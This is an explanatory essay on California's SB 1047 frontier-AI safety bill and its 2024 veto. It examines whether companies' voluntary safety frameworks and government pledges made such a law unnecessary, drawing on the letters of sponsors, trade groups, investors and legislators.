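# Voluntary AI safety frameworks in the debate over California's SB 1047 and its 2024 veto

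## What SB 1047 required and which voluntary commitments existed in 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required companies that train such models to write, publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes, and to answer to the state's Attorney General if they failed to do so.

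Several of those companies had already written similar plans voluntarily, known as safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what safeguards it will apply when it finds them. Leading developers had also made pledges about testing and security to the White House in July 2023, and further pledges at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These commitments raised the question of whether companies' promises to test for catastrophic risks were a reason to require such testing by law or made a law unnecessary.

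Senator Scott Wiener saw AI companies' voluntary commitments as a reason to pass SB 1047. In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, he described the bill as a light-touch measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made." Opponents saw the same commitments as a reason not to pass it. The disagreement was partly about values and partly about the factual question of how much the bill would have added to what the companies had promised.

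### Which models and which harms

The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature sent to the governor applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model counted as a developer itself if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds by regulation. The dollar thresholds could rise with inflation, but only the legislature could change them otherwise.

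Probably no model that existed during the debate met the bill's definition. In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power specified in the definition. The bill was aimed at the next generation of models and the few companies that could afford to train them.

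Its subject was "critical harm", which had four branches:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

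In each case, the model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm. A harm did not count if the model only repeated information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill did not cover deepfakes, discrimination or most other common complaints about AI.

### What developers would have had to do

SB 1047 required developers to do most of the work before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

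The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), the part of the bill closest to the voluntary frameworks. The SSP had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm and a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harm. The testing procedure had to account for the possibility that someone would fine-tune the model, remove its safeguards or connect it to other tools after release. The SSP also had to state the conditions for a full shutdown and the procedure for changing the SSP.

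Two further requirements distinguished an SSP from a statement of good intentions more than its required contents did. The developer had to state its compliance requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them, and it had to carry out the protocol as written, with named senior staff responsible. The public would get a copy redacted for public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and the Attorney General could request the full version. The developer could revise its SSP but had to publish any material change within 30 days.

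Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the finished model could cause a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

Other duties continued for as long as the model was in use:

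- **Audits.** From 1 January 2026 the developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report.
- **Statements of compliance.** Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign one each year for the Attorney General.
- **Incident reports.** It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a critical failure of its controls, or autonomous behaviour that no user had asked for, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.
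- **Whistleblowers.** It could not stop or punish employees who took concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection reached contractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and it covered warnings about dangerous models too small for the rest of the bill.

SB 1047 also set duties for companies that rent out very large computing clusters, chiefly to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

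### Reasonable care, and what the Attorney General could do

SB 1047 mainly required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The phrase comes from negligence law, where it means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Its meaning for frontier AI models was unsettled, so the California Legislature listed factors for a court to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers with comparably powerful models.

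A court judging one company under SB 1047 would have compared it with other developers, which in 2024 were writing voluntary frameworks. The bill also required developers to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from federal standards bodies. Its standard was therefore based partly on industry practice, and a company whose protocol was much less substantial than its competitors' would have had to explain why.

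The Attorney General could bring a civil action for any violation, but could win civil penalties from a developer under the main safety provisions only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that is $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

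Before any harm occurred, the state's main tool was an injunction, a court order to stop doing something or to put it right. The bill did not make injunctions conditional on harm or imminent risk. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin pointed out that, under existing California law, courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Calvin, who was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, called this bar "high but reachable when truly necessary."

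MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* has a slightly different emphasis, reporting that the late amendments focused liability on events that had already happened, though injunctions remained. That is right about most of the monetary liability. But pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action over inadequate precautions before anyone has come to harm, survived in a narrow form. The state could have gone to court over a badly deficient SSP if it could persuade a judge that the danger was serious enough. It could also have sought penalties before any catastrophe for some secondary violations, including retaliation against whistleblowers and misconduct by auditors.

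### How the bill changed on its way to the governor

Wiener had published an outline of his approach in September 2023 as a placeholder bill, SB 294. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate first passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

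The bill changed most on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved it with amendments that Wiener had accepted after criticism from Anthropic and others in industry. Several well-known objections concern provisions removed by the end of August, so it matters which version a speaker had in mind. The table compares the June version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed to amend it, with the final text.

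| | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | SSP must provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Developer must take "reasonable care" |
| State body | New Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | No Division; an existing agency takes over some of its tasks, under a nine-member board |
| Access to the SSP | Developer files it with the Division | Developer publishes a redacted copy; Attorney General can see the rest |
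| Audits | From 2028; no release without an accredited auditor's certificate | From 2026; annual, with no certificate needed for release |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of development cost excluding labour | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of computing power |
| Harm needed for that penalty? | No | Yes, or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Prices | Developers and cluster operators publish uniform price schedules | Dropped |

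Most of these changes made the bill less demanding. The change from assurance to care probably mattered most in principle, because a developer can take every sensible precaution and still be unable to assure anyone that a poorly understood system is safe. The public access requirements, however, became stricter. The June version required developers to give the SSP to a regulator, and by August the bill also required them to publish it. Audits would also have started two years earlier, although they were no longer required before a model's release.

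The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to both FastDemocracy and *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024). Wiener's press releases on the two votes give slightly different totals, 49–15 and 29–9. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it twenty days later.

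### What companies had already written for themselves

The "existing commitments" cited in the debate were of at least three kinds: frameworks that companies wrote for themselves, pledges they made to governments, and federal guidance and orders. These differed in who wrote them, who could change them and what happened if a company ignored them, though people on both sides tended to speak of them as one thing.

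Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorts models into "AI Safety Levels" by how dangerous their capabilities are, and each higher level requires stricter security and deployment safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back a release if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's capabilities.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a test version of its Preparedness Framework. The company would score each model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the scores were medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would stop developing one that remained at critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came in May 2024. It defined "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity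 and machine-learning research. These are points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection. Google DeepMind planned to have the framework working by early 2025, so it was public but not yet fully in operation during the debate over SB 1047.

In a July letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) described SSPs as "broadly similar in spirit" to these three frameworks and to a fourth from Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming. All of them involve testing each new generation of models for catastrophic capabilities and strengthening protections when a model crosses a threshold. By then Anthropic had applied its policy to two major product launches, and it reported that the burden was reasonable for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model.

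The main difference between the voluntary frameworks and SB 1047 was who judged compliance. A company that writes its own framework also interprets it, decides whether it has complied, and can rewrite it at any time, as all three large developers later did. Under SB 1047, the company would still have written its own protocol, but an outside auditor would have reviewed its compliance, and the company would have had to sign an annual statement and let the Attorney General read the unredacted text. The bill would also have banned false or misleading claims about the protocol. Committee staff were perhaps hinting at this difference when they wrote that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement." Compliance would have required little extra work from developers whose claims were accurate, and the auditor or the Attorney General could have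 discovered inaccurate claims.

Anthropic also wrote that a majority of frontier companies already had a plan of this kind. That is true only if fairly few companies count as frontier companies. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI had published no comparable framework when Newsom vetoed the bill, so they had no voluntary framework for the law to duplicate. Meta is the most significant of the four because it was releasing the weights of its most powerful models for anyone to download, and a developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights.

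### What companies had promised to governments

The four had, however, promised to write a safety framework. On 21 May 2024, the day the California Senate first passed SB 1047, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, defining the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, the pledge carried no penalty, and the deadline fell more than four months after the veto.

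The White House voluntary commitments were older and broader. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight non-binding commitments, according to Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies promised internal and external security testing before release. They also agreed to treat model weights as core intellectual property, work on watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. This brought the total to sixteen, the same number as in the Seoul commitments, but only nine companies are on both lists.

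These commitments overlap with SB 1047 on little beyond testing and security. No signatory promised the White House a framework with risk thresholds, a shutdown capability or an annual audit of its compliance. The Biden administration did not present the pledges as a replacement for law. It called them a "critical step" in the fact sheet that announced them, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and said that it would also develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. It is hard to read either statement as an argument against regulation, although both leave room for the view that Congress, not California, should have regulated.

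A third arrangement came on 29 August 2024, the day of the final Senate vote, when the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI was a new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The companies agreed to give it access to major new models for testing before and after release, and to work with it on research into the risks. The agreements covered only these two developers, and AISI had no power to delay a release based on its findings.

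### What the federal government had issued itself

Federal agencies also issued voluntary guidance. NIST published a general AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and AISI published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024. SB 1047 would have given such documents some indirect legal weight in California by requiring developers to consider applicable guidance from AISI and NIST, and by requiring the state's own rules for auditors to be consistent with it.

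Unlike the voluntary commitments, President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 was partly compulsory. Using emergency powers over industrial production, Biden required companies to tell the federal government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Wiener later adopted, and to report how they were protecting the model and what their safety tests had found. A company could comply fully without a safety framework, and the order did not bar it from releasing a model that had done badly in those tests. The order also rested on presidential authority alone, so a later president could revoke it without asking Congress.

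## The argument that existing commitments made a state law unnecessary

Opponents of SB 1047 seldom set this argument out in full. They made it in pieces, usually in a sentence or two of a longer letter about costs, liability and American competitiveness. Put together, the pieces run like this:

1. The leading developers have already pledged to test and safeguard their models.
2. The federal government is already acting on the same risks.
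3. Together, the pledges and the federal work achieve the bill's safety aim.
4. A state law would add cost and a patchwork of conflicting rules, but little safety.

So California should not pass the bill.

Opponents said that companies had made pledges, that the federal government was acting and that a state law would be expensive. They mostly took premise 3 for granted, although the conclusion depends on it. A promise to test models is a reason against a law on testing only if the promise would achieve what the law would.

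### The trade associations

The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of business groups against the bill from March to September 2024, came closest to making the whole argument, though not at first. On 26 March the Chamber, CCIA (2024), the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and six other groups complained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments". At this stage they cited the commitments only to show how far the bill overreached. They argued that federal work made the bill unnecessary, because President Biden's executive order already made developers report their safety tests and NIST was already writing guidelines. A state law, they said, would bring "additional burdens on AI developers without commensurate gains in safety." On 8 May ten groups, among them SIIA (2024), the Software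 and Information Industry Association, repeated most of this to another Senate committee and added that there was no need to "replicate or duplicate" the federal effort.

By the time of the Assembly vote, the coalition was using the commitments differently. It told legislators in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* of 23 August that the country needed a national approach and that "many of our members have signed on to the White House voluntary commitments" for that reason. It also insisted that "the federal government IS acting", and cited AISI's July draft guidance as proof. The pledges, the federal activity and the danger of fragmented rules all appeared in one bullet point, followed by a much longer list of complaints about liability, open source and vague definitions.

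The coalition repeated the point to Newsom on 6 September, in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024). It wrote that many of its members had supported the White House commitments, Biden's executive order and Newsom's own order on AI. "Many" was something of an overstatement, since only sixteen companies had signed the White House commitments, and the fourteen groups behind the letter included associations of advertisers and land title companies. The coalition also told Newsom that it would support a California executive order, or a bill the following year, perhaps one that built on AISI's standards. This offer was a significant concession, because a group that believed the voluntary measures were enough would have had no reason to make it.

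SIIA later sent a separate letter with the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) that put more emphasis on voluntary cooperation. The letter, *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), went to Newsom on 30 August, the day after AISI announced its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In it, the two associations wrote that leading firms were "working closely" with AISI and called this "a sensible way to advance frontier model safety". As an alternative to the bill, they proposed that AISI develop the tests, that companies cooperate, and that California leave the matter to AISI and the companies.

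Other opponents did not rely on the commitments. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts, but it cited no company's pledge. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), several trade groups called the bill "a needless step backward" and warned against copying European regulation. Google, Microsoft and Meta each sent lawmakers a long letter. Google predicted that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The article reported that opponents were mainly stressing the testing requirements and what compliance might cost small businesses.

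### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI was among the opponents best placed to argue that they already did what SB 1047 required. It had a safety framework and had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, but it gave these surprisingly little emphasis in its 21 August letter to Wiener (OpenAI, 2024).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, mentioned the White House commitments twice in his letter. He first correctly said they came before the executive order, but later wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" an executive order "that included a series of voluntary commitments". The commitments were a separate document, and companies do not sign executive orders. The error made a pledge that OpenAI was free to abandon look like part of a federal legal instrument.

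Kwon wrote that these provisions had "reinforced our existing practices" and helped to standardise safety work across the industry. This was the closest he came to claiming that OpenAI's own conduct made the bill unnecessary. He did not name OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was much closer to an SSP than anything in the White House document. He cited the Seoul Declaration, an agreement between governments, but not OpenAI's own pledge at the same summit to publish a framework. If OpenAI's main argument had been that it was already doing what the bill required, Kwon would surely have put both near the top.

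OpenAI's main argument was that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate AI safety. Kwon wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states competing for scarce experts would spread them too thinly. He added that a single set of national rules would help the United States stay ahead of China, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. None of these arguments depended on the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House.

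Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. That is nearly right, because although Kwon mentioned the SSPs and the state bodies that would oversee them, he objected to California being in charge of them rather than to what developers would have to do.

### What investors argued

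Investors made even less use of the commitments. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies, had already published an open letter claiming that the bill would "stifle open-source AI" (Fortune, 2024). On 2 August, its chief legal officer sent Wiener a fuller, 14-page case against the bill, which did not name any company's safety framework or any voluntary pledge (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

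The firm did call the bill "unnecessary", but its reason was that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. Federal law does punish the attacker, but SB 1047 concerned whether the company whose model had helped the attacker had taken precautions beforehand.

Ordinary negligence law might cover careless developers, whom criminal law does not reach. In his July *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Senator Wiener pointed out that people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer in most states, if not all. He said that the bill's liability was far narrower, because only the Attorney General could sue and only after a catastrophe. This understated the bill as it then stood, which also let the Attorney General act on an imminent risk and seek penalties without any harm. Andreessen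 Horowitz replied that existing liability is limited, because contracts between developers and users usually rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. That rule would not protect a developer from claims by the families of people killed in an attack. But to the extent that this reply is right, it weakens the firm's own claim that existing law was enough, because negligence law would often fail to cover careless developers too.

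Much of the letter was about startups. Andreessen Horowitz argued that many startups already raised more than $100 million to train models, that the computing thresholds would soon cover more of them, and that founders could face criminal charges over statements they had to make under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August. The firm also argued that the bill violated the US Constitution. Under the "dormant Commerce Clause", a state may not burden interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. The firm put the benefit to California at "essentially nil", so its claim that the bill was unnecessary supported its constitutional argument as well as its political one.

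Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised an open letter that more than 140 companies signed, including firms in healthcare and finance, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quotes the letter's central principle, that responsibility for misuse should lie "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". This principle is in tension with the voluntary commitments, in which developers had accepted some responsibility for preventing misuse. Y Combinator objected to giving developers that responsibility at all, whether or not they were already taking it on.

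The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) wrote two letters in its own name, and neither used the voluntary commitments as an argument against the bill. In a letter of 6 August, NVCA (2024) cited the executive order's compulsory reporting and NIST's work on guidelines, and predicted new burdens "without proportional safety benefits". It also objected to a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of dangerous capabilities, although the Assembly had removed that requirement from the bill in June. NVCA's *Request for Veto* (2024), dated 12 September, mentioned neither the order nor the commitments and kept to compliance costs, liability and the need for consistent national rules. Yet six days earlier the association had signed the Chamber coalition's letter, which does cite the commitments.

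The likely explanation is that investors were speaking for startups, most of which had made no promises to the White House to cite.

### Promises that could change

Senator Scott Wiener agreed that the companies had made pledges, and he had been trying to write similar practices into law from the start. His 2023 outline bill, SB 294, would have required AI developers to "practice responsible scaling" by testing their most advanced models and telling the state what they would do if they found a danger, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*.

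Wiener's main reason for turning pledges into law, which he gave in the July letter to the investors, was that voluntary commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures." According to The Markup, he said in legislative hearings that nobody knew who would run these companies in a year or five years.

Competition is the more serious of these two worries because it could lead companies to break even sincere promises. Suppose two companies both want to test thoroughly, and one finds a problem that will take three months to fix. If it waits, its rival may take its customers. If it expects the rival to cut corners in the same position, it has a reason to do so first. Unlike a pledge, a law that binds both companies might reassure each that the other won't cut corners.

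Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened their analysis of the bill with a statement by current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special corporate governance arrangements would not change this. The staff called the bill's risk assessments "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect from the industry.

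Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India access to an early OpenAI model without approval, in breach of internal safety rules. He concluded that companies should not "be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately" when money and reputation are at stake. The incident happened before the White House commitments and OpenAI's framework, so it does not show that anyone broke either. Kokotajlo also believed that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it. Only the second is likely, because the bill's whistleblower protection might have applied but its main duties probably would not have. Even in 2024, the most advanced models were still far below the bill's computing threshold.

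The word "codifies" was a weak point in Wiener's reply. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener told Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill, in August that the bill's requirements "comport with" what the largest developers had promised the White House and in Seoul. That was a fair description of the requirements for testing and for safeguards against severe risks, but not of the audits, incident reports and penalties. The Chamber coalition was right when it said in March that the bill went further than any voluntary commitment.

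But if the bill went much further than the pledges, as the coalition observed, the pledges could not replace the bill unless everything it added was useless. The coalition's observation therefore supported opponents' claim that the bill was burdensome but undercut their claim that existing measures already met its aim.

### Whether Washington was acting

"The federal government is acting" can refer to guidance or to binding rules. In the summer of 2024 there was plenty of federal guidance, but the main binding measure that opponents could cite was the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order. NVCA overstated even that requirement when it wrote that companies must disclose their test results "to guarantee" that their systems were safe, since disclosing the results did not guarantee anything about the systems.

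Kwon also pointed to Congress, where he said lawmakers had introduced bills "to regulate frontier AI models". He named three that OpenAI supported, which he said would give AISI congressional backing, widen access to AI research resources and strengthen the AI workforce. None of these measures would require developers to test a model or withhold a dangerous one.

Wiener did not expect Congress to do more. He told Lofgren that, apart from the law against TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data", and that California had acted in its place on data privacy, social media and net neutrality. He also worried that Republicans would repeal the executive order, as their party's July platform had promised.

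The California Chamber of Commerce answered both points in its September letter to Newsom. It argued that the federal government was working on AI, as it had not on privacy and social media, and that the possible result of an election was no reason to hurry, since California could still pass a law the following year. The second answer is stronger than it may look, because a veto in 2024 did not stop the legislature from trying again in 2025. But the veto meant at least another year without binding rules, and how much that mattered depended on how fast the models would improve, which nobody knew.

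OpenAI's Kwon argued that frontier AI should be a federal responsibility. One can believe that while admitting that the federal government has so far done little. But if a state must wait for a federal law that may never come, in practice nobody regulates in the meantime. Wiener noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended in 2023 that the government license advanced models, which would have been considerably more intrusive than SB 1047.

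### Cost and conflicting rules

The argument also depended on the claim that the bill would cost a lot and achieve little. Committee staff rejected the first part, writing that the requirements were "not onerous" because they applied only to the most expensive models and broadly matched national and international guidelines. Wiener added that companies could not escape the requirements by moving to another state, since the bill covered anyone who did business in California. He said opponents of the state's 2018 privacy law had also predicted an exodus, which did not happen. That precedent is limited evidence about SB 1047, but it is a reason to discount the more dramatic forecasts.

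The claim that SB 1047 duplicated federal work was stronger for some parts of the bill than for others. The coalition's best example, in the May letter that SIIA signed, concerned companies that rent out large computing clusters. Biden had told federal agencies to develop expectations for how such companies should check their customers' identity, and SB 1047 would have created what the coalition called "similar but different" rules for the same businesses. A cloud provider could reasonably object to that. But the SSP requirement duplicated no federal rule, because none required developers to write a safety framework. The bill also used the executive order's computing threshold and referred developers to NIST's guidance, which lowered the risk of conflict, though other states could still have passed different laws.

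### If the companies were already doing it

Wiener repeatedly told investors that the bill asked large developers only for what they had already agreed to do. This was reassuring, but it raised the question of why a law was needed if the companies were keeping their promises.

If the companies do what they have promised, the law would burden them little, as Wiener said, but it would also change little. The law would change a great deal if they do not, but it would then be a heavy burden rather than the "light touch" he described.

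This argument wrongly treats the companies as a single group whose behaviour stays the same. SB 1047 would also have bound developers without a framework, such as Meta, and later entrants that had signed no commitments, if they trained a large enough model. A company that already took expensive precautions might even have gained from a rule that imposed them on its rivals. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener made this point the following year, when it said that his next bill, SB 53, would turn voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field".

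A law is also harder to abandon than a voluntary framework, which a company can drop at will. Under SB 1047, a developer that weakened its SSP would still have owed reasonable care. This matters only if some company would otherwise have backed out of its commitments. The bill would have placed a modest burden on developers that stayed careful in order to give the public some protection against any that did not.

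Outsiders also cannot always tell whether a company is keeping a promise or quietly breaking it. The bill's checks on what developers "already claim to implement", in the committee staff's phrase, would have been useful even if every company turned out to be honest, because they would have given the public a reason to believe the companies.

Finally, the law would have penalized companies financially for breaking their promises, though perhaps less heavily than either side implied. A leading company might well accept a first penalty of a tenth of its computing costs to launch a product on time. Damages after a disaster and the possibility that a court would stop a release were stronger deterrents.

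These additions would have required even careful companies to pay auditors, find an executive willing to sign the annual statement, and accept some risk that a court would judge their precautions inadequate in hindsight. Whether the protection justified these burdens depends largely on how likely a major developer was to cut back its safeguards and how much damage might follow. Neither Wiener nor his opponents tried to estimate this in their letters.

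### Could the duties be both unworkable and already met?

Some opponents seemed to argue both that developers were already doing what the bill required and that they could not do it. SIIA and CTA told Newsom in the same letter that leading firms were already working with AISI on the safety of their models and that the bill would force developers "to attempt the impossible". The Chamber coalition praised the voluntary commitments and condemned the bill's "unrealistic guarantees".

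The companies' commitments and the trade associations' objections mostly concerned different things. The companies had promised to run tests, which they could do without being able to guarantee that a model would never cause harm. The trade associations said that giving such a guarantee was impossible, or, as SIIA and CTA put it, that developers could not anticipate "every way that their models could be misused".

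This objection was strong in the spring. The March version required developers to determine that a model would have no hazardous capability before training it, which the coalition called a "catch-22" because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist. The April revision had the same problem in an exemption. Committee staff agreed that asking for such an assessment in advance was confusing, and the Assembly removed the provision in June.

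The staff also had doubts about the bill's treatment of fine-tuning. The bill left the original developer responsible for a model until someone else had retrained it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model "covered". Yet OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The staff put that at roughly 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with a leaked figure of 13 trillion for GPT-4's original training. On those numbers, an outsider could begin to alter a model with about one 65-millionth of the text used to train it. The staff wrote of the demand that developers guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of changes, "It is not clear that this is possible."

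By September the objection had lost much of its force, because the final bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. The coalition nevertheless told Newsom that SB 1047 was like making an engine designer promise that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with the engine, and then holding the designer "automatically liable" if someone did. Liability under the bill would not have been automatic, because a developer who had taken reasonable care would have had a defence. The coalition also asked a better question in the letter, which was whether it could ever be reasonable to go ahead with a model if the developer could not rule out a catastrophe. It probably could, since negligence law does not generally require people to eliminate every risk. But no court had applied the standard to a frontier model, so a company's lawyers could not have told it with much confidence how much care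 was enough.

A company can, without contradiction, test every model it builds, intend to keep doing so, and still object to a law that lets the Attorney General sue over the quality of the tests. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, thought fear of liability was the real source of the opposition. "Liability is alien to tech," he told The Markup. "That's what they're worried about."

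A company that takes this position can no longer use its pledges to show that the law is unnecessary, because the pledges do not include liability. It has to argue that enforcement would do harm. The trade associations SIIA and CTA made such an argument, writing that the methods for measuring AI safety "remain in their infancy", so a developer would face legal penalties under standards that nobody had yet worked out. In March, the coalition had asked the legislature to let AISI finish its work first, and said that safety protocols based on AISI's standards "could be considered" afterward.

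## The argument that safety practice was too young to write into law

The argument that AI safety methods were still at an early stage did not depend on companies' promises. On this view, nobody yet knew how to test an AI model for catastrophic risk well enough for a state to require it, so legislators should wait while companies and standards bodies continued developing the tests.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing commitments made a law unnecessary. If the tests are too unreliable to enforce, a company's promise to run them protects the public less than it seems to. An opponent of the bill can use both arguments only by saying that voluntary work is the best anyone can do for now, which is a weaker claim than that it is enough.

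Immature tests support a narrower conclusion than most opponents drew. They are a good reason for the state not to decide which tests developers must run or what counts as passing, but it is much less clear why they should stop the state from requiring developers to publish their own plans and tell the truth about them. Anthropic accepted that the science was young and based an alternative version of the bill on this distinction.

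### Meta and the members of Congress

In June 2024, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, sent Wiener a letter accusing him of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Sherman wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety testing the bill required, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use.

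A month earlier, however, Meta had signed the Seoul commitments, which it could not keep without some way of measuring risk. The pledge and the letter are still compatible, because the pledge gave Meta until February 2025 and let it choose its own thresholds. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let the state sue if Meta's tests were inadequate.

Wiener publicly answered Meta that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-source releases, and that some in the industry opposed any regulation at all. He did not address the missing standards. By August the two sides had not moved much closer. Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, said the company shared Wiener's goals but that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

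Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI, also made this argument in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the necessary standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". She said that the bill required companies to follow guidance from industry and NIST "which does not yet exist". She argued that developers' liability would depend on such guidance, even though they had no standardised way to confirm that a model could cause a critical harm.

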